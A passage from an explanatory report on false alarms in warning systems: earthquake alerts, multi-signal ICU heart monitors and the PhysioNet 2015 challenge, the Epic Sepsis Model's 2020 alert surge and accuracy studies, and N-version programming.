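The December alert caused a political dispute within days. Governor Gavin Newsom of California said it put "a spotlight" on the Trump administration's cuts to federal agencies. The Department of the Interior, which includes USGS, said the cause was "purely technical" and called his remarks irresponsible. Neither side offered evidence that staffing had affected the equipment or the software. Some Californians also remembered an October night in 2023, when MyShake woke people with the same sound because a time zone mix-up caused a test alarm to go off at 3:19 a.m.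 instead of 10:19 a.m. That mistake did not involve a sensor or classifier.

There is little sign that people abandoned the MyShake app. In December 2025, KQED reported that it had been downloaded 4 million times. In June 2026, a release from the governor's office, carried by EIN Presswire as *California's earthquake warning system notified over one million people*, put the figure at 4.5 million. Download counts don't measure how many people later turned the alerts off or began to ignore them. The section on experiments with people who check alarms covers the habit of ignoring them.

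Surveys give more detail, but they cover real earthquakes that some recipients did not feel. Stogaitis reports that 79% of Android users who got an alert but felt no earthquake still found the alert very helpful. After the Marmara earthquake, people who had felt nothing were no more likely than others to call the alert unhelpful, but they were more likely to say they would trust the next one less. The respondents had chosen to take part, and they could learn from the news that the earthquake was real. People warned of an earthquake that never happened may react more harshly.

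Late and missing alerts also damage trust. Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception*, used a language model to analyse 511 posts on X about Google's alerts after the Marmara earthquake. People tended to judge an alert's accuracy by whether it arrived before the shaking. In four of the 35 posts complaining about the system, people said the warning was too short. The other 31 came from people who had expected an alert but received none. The people who posted were a self-selected group, and they had no false alarm to complain about. Even so, the posts suggest that a system that waits for more stations to avoid a rare false alarm can lose users' trust whenever a real earthquake occurs.

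## Bedside heart monitors that check one signal against another

Earthquake networks combine many sensors of the same kind, so thunder or an explosion can mislead them all. An intensive care monitor measures a heartbeat in up to three physically different ways, so a fault that ruins one measurement often leaves the others intact. Software that compares the signals can reject many false alarms that a single signal would cause. The benefit shrinks when the patient moves, because movement can disturb several signals at once.

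### Three ways to detect a heartbeat

An electrocardiogram (ECG) measures the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each beat produces a sharp spike, the QRS complex. The monitor counts these spikes to find the heart rate, and uses their shape and timing to detect abnormal rhythms (arrhythmias).

The other two signals come from the blood the heart pumps. A clip on a finger shines light through the skin and records the photoplethysmogram (PPG), which rises and falls with each pulse. A catheter in an artery directly measures blood pressure, which peaks with each beat. Both signals peak slightly after the QRS complex because the pulse takes time to travel from the heart. Tejedor, García and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Physiological Signals Fusion Techniques for Improving Heartbeat Detection*, note that software has to allow for this delay when it matches beats across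 signals.

If the electrodes fall off, the software finds no heartbeats in the ECG, just as it would in asystole, when the heart has stopped. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms Using Different Methods of Probability and Class Assignment* gives this as a reason to analyse other signals at the same time. The finger clip and the catheter don't depend on the electrodes, so they still record a pulse. A stopped heart could not produce one, so a good pulse signal from either sensor is enough to show that the asystole alarm is false. A flat pulse signal is much weaker evidence that the alarm is real, because the clip may have slipped off too.

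### How many bedside alarms are false

*Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* (Clifford, Long and colleagues, 2008) cites an observational study in a multidisciplinary intensive care unit that recorded 2,942 alarms over 298 monitored hours. The study found that 86% of the alarms were false and another 6% were true but clinically irrelevant. It covered every type of alarm from the monitors it tracked, including low oxygen and abnormal blood pressure.

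The other widely cited false-alarm rate, 88.8%, covers only arrhythmia alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues reported it in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), after storing all the monitor data from five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. Their monitors produced about 2.6 million alarms, most of them silent text messages, but 187 per bed per day were audible. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms of six arrhythmia types and judged 11,251 of them false.

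One patient accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. A conduction disorder had made this patient's QRS complexes very small in most of the ECG, so the software kept missing heartbeats. A lasting mismatch like this between one patient and one algorithm can produce thousands of false alarms with the same cause. Even if all 5,725 alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

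The share of false alarms varies widely with the patients, the equipment and the type of alarm. Clifford and colleagues found that 42.7% of 5,386 life-threatening arrhythmia alarms from patients with arterial catheters were false. The share ranged from 23.1% for an extremely fast heart rate to 90.7% for asystole. They also describe a children's unit with newer monitors where only about 5% of all alarms were false, though that record covers just 196 hours.

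Drew and colleagues rated the ECG as poor in only 9% of the false alarms in San Francisco, so bad recordings were not the main cause. The monitors received seven leads, or views of the heart's electrical activity, calculated from five electrodes. Among the false asystole alarms that the team checked for a clear QRS complex, 91% had one in at least one lead. Better use of the ECG would have prevented many of these alarms without an additional sensor.

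### Weighting each signal by its quality

When two signals give different heart rates, the software can weight each one by a signal quality index, a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (excellent). Clifford and colleagues explain that this index can use physical limits, such as the fastest rate at which blood pressure can change. It can also use agreement between signals. If beats appear in the ECG and in the pulse within the expected delay, both signals are probably good, because noise rarely produces matching beats by chance.

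One method tracks the heart rate with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next value and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The noisier a measurement is assumed to be, the less it changes the prediction. The method multiplies the assumed noise by e^(1/s − 1), where s is the signal's quality index. This factor is 1 for a perfect signal, 2.7 for s = 0.5 and about 8,100 for s = 0.1. At s = 0.1, the new measurement has practically no effect, and the estimate depends on earlier ones.

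The method then combines the heart rates from different signals. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two rates, and let η be the difference between a measured rate and its predicted value. Leaving aside a factor for each device's known accuracy, the calculation sets d = (η/s)² for each signal and takes

combined rate = (d₂x₁ + d₁x₂) / (d₁ + d₂).

A rate gets more weight if it is close to the prediction or comes from a good signal. Suppose the filter predicts 80 beats per minute, a perfect ECG gives 60, and a poor pulse signal with s = 0.2 gives 85. Without the quality index, the combined rate would be about 84, because the pulse rate is closer to the prediction. With the index, it is about 70. The index matters because a heart can slow suddenly, and a method that always favoured the expected rate would hide the emergencies the monitor is meant to detect.

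Clifford and colleagues also tested a simpler check on their 5,386 alarms. When the ECG triggered an alarm, their algorithm examined 20 seconds of arterial pressure. If the pressure waveform looked normal and its heart rate contradicted the alarm, the algorithm suppressed it. This removed 59.7% of the false alarms overall and 93.5% of those for asystole. The only true alarms it suppressed were for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues (2019) report in *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* that it suppressed 9.4% of these. These figures imply that the positive predictive value rose from 57% to about 76%.

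### The PhysioNet challenge of 2015

PhysioNet, an online archive of physiological recordings, and the Computing in Cardiology conference held an open competition on false alarms in 2015. *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes the 1,250 recordings supplied, each ending in an alarm from a bedside monitor. The recordings came from three manufacturers' equipment, and experts had labelled every alarm true or false. Competitors could train their programs on 750 recordings, and the organisers kept the other 500, from different patients, for a hidden test.

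Each recording contained two ECG leads and at least one pulse signal, either PPG or arterial pressure. Mousavi, Fotoohinasab and Afghah (2020), in *Single-modal and multi-modal false arrhythmia alarm reduction*, list the alarms in the training set:

| Alarm | Meaning | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No heartbeat for at least 4 seconds | 22 | 100 |
| Extreme bradycardia | Fewer than 40 beats per minute for 5 beats in a row | 46 | 43 |
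| Extreme tachycardia | More than 140 beats per minute for 17 beats in a row | 131 | 9 |
| Ventricular tachycardia | At least 5 ventricular beats at more than 100 per minute | 89 | 252 |
| Ventricular flutter or fibrillation | Rapid oscillation instead of distinct beats for at least 4 seconds | 6 | 52 |

A typical entry first judged the quality of each signal and discarded stretches that were flat or too noisy. It then located the heartbeats in each usable signal, calculated the heart rate, and applied a test specific to the alarm. For example, it could suppress an asystole alarm if a trusted signal showed regular beats during the supposed pause. *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the best entries used hand-written rules rather than learned classifiers.

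The organisers scored the entries with the formula

score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN),

where TP is the number of true alarms kept, TN the false alarms suppressed, FP the false alarms kept and FN the true alarms suppressed. Suppressing a true alarm therefore cost five times as much as keeping a false one. On the training set, a program that kept every alarm would score 39, and one that suppressed every alarm would score 24. Clifford, Silva and colleagues, in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, list Filip Plesinger and three colleagues as the winners of the real-time event, with 81.39 on the hidden test.

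### What thirty more seconds can buy

Programs in the real-time event could use only data from before the alarm. A second, retrospective event added the 30 seconds after it. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* (Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2016) summarises the results as a trade-off. In real time, programs could suppress 88% of the false alarms, but they also suppressed 8% of the true ones. With the additional data, they could suppress 80% of the false alarms and lost 1% of the true ones.

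Which result is better depends on the share of alarms that are true. In the training set, 39% were true, and with that mix the real-time result would score about 80 and the retrospective one about 86. In San Francisco, only 11% of the arrhythmia alarms were true. If the same suppression rates held there, the real-time result would score higher, at about 85 against 82. The real-time program would remove 900 more false alarms in the month but lose 98 more true ones. A hospital that considered losing a true alarm more than about nine times as bad as keeping a false one would still prefer the retrospective program. Au-Yeung and colleagues note that finding the right ratio would take a lengthy analysis of the risks to patients and the effects of false alarms on staff.

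Delaying an alarm to see whether an abnormal rhythm lasts can also be dangerous. Drew and colleagues found 12 true episodes of ventricular tachycardia that lasted at least 30 seconds, excluding those of one patient whose implanted device stopped each attack. All 12 were life-threatening, so the team rejected requiring the rhythm to last 30 seconds before the alarm sounds, but considered 10 seconds reasonable.

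### Movement and weak pulses

Mousavi, Fotoohinasab and Afghah justify combining signals by arguing that independent channels suffer from different noise, so a clean channel can expose a disturbance in another. This argument applies well to a loose electrode but poorly to a moving patient because, as Tejedor and colleagues point out, noise from movement and electrical interference tends to appear in all the ECG leads at once.

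In one false alarm in San Francisco, six of the seven ECG leads displayed what looked like ventricular tachycardia, while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. Drew and colleagues suspect that the patient was right-handed and was doing something like brushing their teeth. Only the clean lead, which compares the left arm with the left leg, did not use the right-arm electrode. The monitor also calculated a breathing rate of 162 per minute, because it measured breathing through the ECG electrodes. Even when the patient is still, the number of leads overstates the redundancy. Six of the seven, including the clean one, come from the voltages at three electrodes, and any two of those six determine the other four.

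The arterial pressure and PPG remained normal throughout that alarm, so either could have refuted it. A PPG from a finger clip on the moving hand might not have, because the movement could have disturbed it too. The share of false alarms that a pulse signal can refute depends on how often it is usable when the ECG is wrong, not on how often it is usable overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the PPG is usable 95% of the time overall but only half the time when movement has disturbed the ECG. It could then refute 95% of the false alarms from loose electrodes, which don't affect the PPG, but only 50% of those from movement.

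Movement can also make the quality index unreliable. Agreement between signals is good evidence against random noise, but a regular movement that shakes both an electrode and the finger clip could produce matching false beats. Clifford and colleagues also mention that activity makes disturbances more frequent and raises the heart rate. The recordings therefore tend to become less reliable just when the heart rate is really changing.

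These problems make the results for the arterial pressure check look somewhat better than they would for all patients. Drew and colleagues explain that staff sedate patients with arterial catheters to keep them from pulling the line out, so these patients move less. Tests on them therefore include less of the movement that can disturb both signals at once. Many patients also have no catheter. In San Francisco, an arterial pressure signal was available for only 28% of the arrhythmia alarms, compared with 96% for the PPG.

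Some dangerous rhythms also weaken the pulse. In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood, so the PPG fades much as it would if the clip had slipped. Software that treats the weak signal as poor quality will ignore it and keep the alarm. This is safe, but it also keeps the false alarm when a patient's movement has ruined both signals. In ventricular tachycardia, arterial pressure sometimes stays normal during a real attack, so an accurate pressure signal leads the software to suppress a true alarm.

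### Checks in a working hospital unit

Bitan, O'Connor and colleagues tested alarms that combined several signals in a working ten-bed unit for heart and chest surgery (*Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*, 2012). Every monitor ran five hand-written rules alongside its ordinary alarms for 85 days. Each rule required several readings to be abnormal together, such as a sudden rise in heart rate and a fall in arterial pressure.

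Only 29% of the new alarms were false, compared with about 80% in earlier studies of ordinary monitors. Accuracy varied greatly between rules. About 80% of the 221 alarms from the rule for a fast heart rate with low pressure were true. The rule for tamponade, in which fluid around the heart stops it from filling, raised 24 alarms, and only one was true. That rule relied partly on the pressure in a central vein, which appears too high when staff give fluids through the same line. Tamponade was also very rare, with one true alarm in 564 patient days, so even a few errors were enough to make most of the rule's alarms false.

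When a rule needs several sensors, artefacts cause it to fail at a rate no higher than the sum of the sensors' artefact rates, and the rate reaches that sum only if the artefacts never overlap. Bitan and colleagues instead warn that the rule's failure rate is at least this sum. Their concern still matters in practice, because a rule that needs every sensor can miss an emergency when any one of them is faulty or absent. The study relied on nurses and doctors to report events that the rules had missed, so it may have undercounted them. It also could not show whether staff responded better, because the new alarms sounded the same as the old ones.

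### Learned models since the challenge

The challenge recordings became a standard test for learned models. Au-Yeung and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on measurements of signal quality and heart rhythm. It scored 79.89 in real time on the hidden test, but kept only 74% of the true alarms for slow heart rates. The team then replaced the slow-heart-rate part of the model with a rule that uses the most reliable signal. This raised the score to 83.08, which they called the highest published. They made the change after seeing the test result, so the higher score is weaker evidence of how the program would perform on new patients. They suggest that the slow-heart-rate recordings in the training and test sets differed considerably.

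Deep neural networks can learn directly from the waveforms, but 750 recordings is a small training set for them. Mousavi, Fotoohinasab and Afghah trained separate networks for the ECG, PPG and arterial pressure and combined their outputs. Their model kept 93.9% of true alarms and suppressed 92.1% of false ones. They measured this on only the 220 training recordings that contained all three signals, not on the hidden test set.

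Zhou and colleagues report a better real-time result on the hidden test than any entry in the original competition. Their network compares the seconds before the alarm with an earlier stretch from the same patient, which helps it distinguish a sudden change from that patient's usual rhythm. It also receives the output of Plesinger's hand-written rules. The rules and the network work differently, but neither can recover a heartbeat that no sensor captured.

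*From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a model for wearable heart monitors that combines an ECG with an accelerometer and learns how much weight to give each one from moment to moment. The accelerometer does not measure the heartbeat, but the movement it records can show when the ECG is likely to be wrong. Accuracy was 99.5% on clean recordings and 88.2% when the added noise was four times as powerful as the signal. The false positive rate was 0.09%. If that applied to every heartbeat, someone with a heart rate of 70 would still have about 90 false positives a day. The tests used a standard ECG archive with artificial noise added, and recordings of healthy volunteers walking, running and gesturing, so they do not show how the model would perform in intensive care.

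*Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2022) reviews 69 papers and warns that developers wrote many of them about their own systems, and that studies of unsuccessful systems are less likely to be published. Au-Yeung and colleagues say their program would still miss some true alarms, which is an obstacle to using it at the bedside. One earlier system did learn at the bedside, in the children's unit that Clifford and colleagues describe. It trained on one patient's data at a time and performed almost as well as the newest commercial monitors.

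### What the staff can see

Nurses and doctors who check an alarm may make the same error as the monitor. The bedside screens in San Francisco displayed only two of the seven ECG leads. In the toothbrushing example, the clean lead was not one of them, so a nurse who read only the ECG on the screen would have seen what looked like a dangerous rhythm. The pulse signals, or a look at the patient, would have been better evidence. Harvey (2023), in *A new algorithm for an old problem*, warns that mistaking movement for ventricular tachycardia can lead to unnecessary drugs, heart catheter procedures and even implanted devices. Drew and colleagues recommend letting staff display and print every lead in a single step.

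Comparing signals does not reduce alarms that are true but need no response. Excluding the patient with the implanted device, 93% of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms in San Francisco were for episodes too short to need treatment. Another alarm, for a slower ventricular rhythm, sounded 4,361 times that month. About 95% of these alarms were false, and treatment guidelines recommend no action even for the true ones. The hospital changed the alarm to a silent text message, which Drew and colleagues expected to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month without a new sensor or algorithm.

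## One sepsis model in many hospitals

A bedside monitor's mistake usually affects one patient, but when hundreds of hospitals run the same model, one outside change can cause mistakes in all of them at once. A well-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.7 million adult hospitalisations for sepsis a year in the United States, and cites evidence that mortality rises by 4% with each hour of delay in treatment. Sepsis is also hardest to diagnose in its early hours. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who has studied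 the model there, explains that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards, but often not while it is developing.

### From patient record to alert

More than half of US hospitals use electronic record software made by Epic Systems. The sepsis model runs inside that software and combines data that staff and devices already enter there, including vital signs such as temperature and heart rate, laboratory values, diagnoses, age and medicines. Doctors' orders also affect the score, because a blood test order produces a laboratory value and an antibiotic order produces an entry in the medication record.

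The first version, which Epic released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

During training, a penalty on large weights made the model less likely to fit quirks of the training data. That data covered more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The second version, which followed in 2022, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Both versions use the simplest sensor fusion design, a single model that receives all the data.

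Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the threshold for an alert. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes two Houston emergency departments where a warning popped up when a doctor or nurse opened the record of a patient whose score had reached 6. A person still decides whether to treat the patient.

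By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of the sepsis model, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

### The surge of 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, examined whether the number of alerts had really risen there and elsewhere. They collected the first version's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, between 3 November 2019 and 25 April 2020. They applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital,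 counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| On the day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
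| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The main comparison is between the week that began 21 days before the first case and the week that began 21 days after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, but the number of alerts rose by 43%, so the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. Before the first case, this share had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks.

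Wong and colleagues plotted each hospital separately and did not compare the four health systems. The share of patients with an alert generally rose in the larger hospitals and varied more in the smaller ones. The data ended on 25 April and include 41 days after the first case, so every system must have had its first case by about 15 March, and the surges probably overlapped.

The average number of alerts rose in 2020 and stayed high for weeks, whereas the burst calculation in the first section kept each site's average fixed. Hospitals could hardly borrow staff from one another to handle the extra alerts, because the pandemic was straining all of them.

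### Sicker patients or a misled model

Wong and colleagues counted alerts without checking which patients had sepsis, so they could not tell how many of the alerts were false. The surge may have occurred because more of the patients were developing sepsis, or because a distribution shift made the model less accurate.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer relatively healthy patients. Losing these patients raises the share of patients with an alert, but it cannot raise the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have been 14%, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from higher scores.

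Many of those patients were in danger. During the first wave, more than a quarter of people in hospital with COVID-19 needed a transfer to intensive care or died. But the model's training data ended in 2015, and Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes the false alerts at Michigan to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that would once have pointed to a bacterial infection could now come from the coronavirus. Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts may have been of little use, because many hospitals had designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis.

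The two explanations overlap, because an influx of sicker patients also changes the inputs. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model's first version performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other symptoms of very sick patients.

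Most of the additional alerts could have been false even if the model had not become less accurate. In Michigan before the pandemic, 12% of the patients with an alert at the same threshold had sepsis. If that share also applied to the 410 additional alerts a day, about 360 of them were false. Finding out how many false alerts the distribution shift added would require a review of the patients' records, which the published study did not include.

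### How accurate the two versions are

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays, and 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. It missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, while Epic, the developer, had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

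An interviewee told MedCity News (2021) that the alerts also seemed to cause moral distress among the nurses who had to check them, because each new warning made the nurses wonder whether they were failing the patient.

The second version is better. Wong and colleagues (2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the systems for the first version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second. When they set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was 7% to 14% for the first version and 13% to 26% for the second. Even in the best of the four systems, about three in four patients with an alert did not have sepsis.

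A model's measured accuracy also depends on what counts as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, without showing the scores to staff. Depending on which of three official definitions they used, 1.2% to 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms was 9, where the positive predictive value was 11.4%. The positive predictive values for the other two definitions were lower, at 5.9% and 6.8%.

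### One stay, many predictions

A patient who stays in hospital for four days receives nearly 400 scores, and researchers can evaluate the model per stay or per prediction. A preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluates the second version both ways, using 31,951 stays in three hospitals near Boston and a threshold of 25.

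The positive predictive value was 14.5% when counted by hospital stay, or about six false alarms for each true one. It was about 4% when counted by prediction, or 24 false alarms for each true one. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

For the count by stay, Tuttle and colleagues took one score from each stay. If the patient developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began; otherwise, it was the highest score of the whole stay. An alert three days before sepsis did not count as a false alarm, because it fell outside the eight hours. For the count by prediction, they took a score every hour, the highest of the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. An alert three days early counted as a false alarm, and a patient without sepsis whose score stayed high added another false alarm every hour.

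An example with invented numbers shows how much the time limit matters. Suppose 100 patients each score above the alert threshold at 24 hourly checks, and 14 of them develop sepsis within an hour after the last check. If sepsis at any later time makes an alert true, 14% of the alerts are true. If sepsis must begin within eight hours, only the last eight alerts for each of those 14 patients are true, which is 112 of 2,400, or less than 5%.

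The four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues show the same effect. The last two columns of this table both count predictions and differ only in how soon sepsis had to follow:

| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | True alarms, by stay | True alarms, by prediction: sepsis within 12 hours | True alarms, by prediction: sepsis later in the stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
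| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 3% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 5% | 14% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 5% | 24% |

Without the 12-hour limit, the count by prediction was close to the count by stay everywhere except at Emory. Most of the gap therefore comes from the time limit rather than from counting the same patient repeatedly.

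The count by stay can suit a hospital that uses the first alert to put a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay. A doctor who has to decide whether to act each time she opens a record and gets a warning may find the count by prediction closer to her experience. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the AUC by stay is misleading in any case, because it compares an eight-hour window for patients with sepsis to a whole stay for everyone else. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave within hours, which gave their scores less time to rise.

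### A score that repeats the doctor's suspicion

The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor. If a doctor suspected sepsis and started antibiotics, the next score could rise and trigger an alert. That alert would partly reflect the doctor's own suspicion, even though it looked like independent confirmation. Epic had also trained the model to predict when staff intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests, rather than when the illness began.

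Researchers at the University of Michigan tested how much this mattered by excluding scores the model gave after staff had acted. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that accuracy was 62% for scores given before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% for scores given before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. Using only data from before any tests or treatment, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The Houston results fit this pattern. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero.

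Epic responded to the Michigan findings by saying that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes. Dutta and colleagues know of one such study, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the model's alerts. They consider the study prone to bias, partly because greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to identify more of the mild cases.

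When the model's inputs reflect what staff suspect, its errors become correlated with theirs. If a doctor wrongly suspects sepsis and treats it, the treatment raises the score, which then seems to confirm the suspicion. If no one suspects sepsis in a patient who has it, no treatment enters the record and the score stays lower. The model is therefore least useful for patients whose sepsis the staff have missed. In the Michigan study of 2018 and 2019, it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

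Validation studies can overlook these shared misses. The most common research definition of sepsis requires orders for a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis no one suspected counts as not having it, and the model's failure to raise an alert counts as correct. An alert can also appear correct because it prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledged both problems in their 2026 study but found no sign that the second version had changed how often patients met the definition.

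The second version seems to depend less on the staff's suspicion. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for judging how severe sepsis is), the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they used only scores from before cultures or antibiotics, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. The lactate result is hard to interpret because a measure of precision also rose, from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the comparison also changed which patients remained in the analysis.

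Reliance on test orders can be another common cause of errors. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a model that learned to associate lactate orders with sepsis. If a new policy requires the test more often, the model becomes less accurate even though the patients are the same. A national guideline could have this effect in many hospitals at once.

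### What hospitals can change

Hospitals can set their own thresholds. In the four health systems of the 2026 study, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. Using the same threshold of 25 everywhere, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, would have caught fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. In reply to the 2021 validation, Epic said that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). At Mass General Brigham, however, more than half of the alerts were false at every threshold. A threshold that suited last year's patients also does not prevent a surge like the one in 2020.

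Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts. Two scores for the same patient 15 minutes apart rely on nearly the same data, so the second alert adds little evidence. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing alerts for eight hours after the first would greatly reduce their number in the four systems, although most of the remaining alerts would still be false. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same eight-hour silence lowered the AUC by prediction from 0.62 to 0.53, because early false alarms suppressed alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. This does little harm if staff keep watching the patient after the first alert, but if they dismiss that alert, they may not get a second one in time.

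The evidence for retraining on local data is promising but indirect. Mass General Brigham trained the second version on about 250,000 of its own encounters, and the model's AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.84. The AUC was 0.62 in the hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, which used the version without local training. But the patients differed, and Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate results for each hour after admission, which may have lowered the 0.62. All four health systems in the 2026 study had retrained the model, so that study cannot show what retraining added.

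Local training should make hospitals' errors less alike, because each hospital's model weighs the data differently, but all the models still share some weaknesses. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the second version's scores in the first hour unless a complete blood count result is available. Between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases in the four systems occurred in the first hour, before that result was available.

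A retrained model also becomes less accurate over time. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examined a different sepsis model, trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. For every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have among 100 patients from the earlier period.

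Switching the model off is the quickest response to a surge, and Michigan could do it because its nurses complained and a committee had the authority to act. The hospital probably lost little, because the first version had found few neglected cases there. Staff elsewhere have also supported switching off a sepsis alert. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) surveyed trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital with a rule-based alert from another company. Of the 67 who found the hospital's sepsis tools at least partly unhelpful, 59 supported a plan to deactivate the alert temporarily, and 46 complained of alerts for patients already receiving treatment. Only 14% of the trainees responded, so those annoyed by the alert may be overrepresented.

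Each hospital has to notice a surge for itself. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, Epic's model did not need review by the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and no formal system monitors its performance across hospitals. Wong and colleagues published their comparison of the 24 hospitals in November 2021, 19 months after the nurses in Michigan complained.

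## Do separately built models make different mistakes?

Hospitals that use the same company's sepsis model share its weaknesses. A hospital could add a second model from another company, but this helps only if the two models tend to be wrong about different patients. Software engineers studied the same problem long before learned classifiers were common, using programs that people had written separately.

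### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting one another. Every version runs on each input, and a majority vote decides the output. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where backup components had made machines much more reliable. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that software may not benefit in the same way. Hardware components wear out at different times, but a software design fault is present from the start, and several versions may contain the same one.

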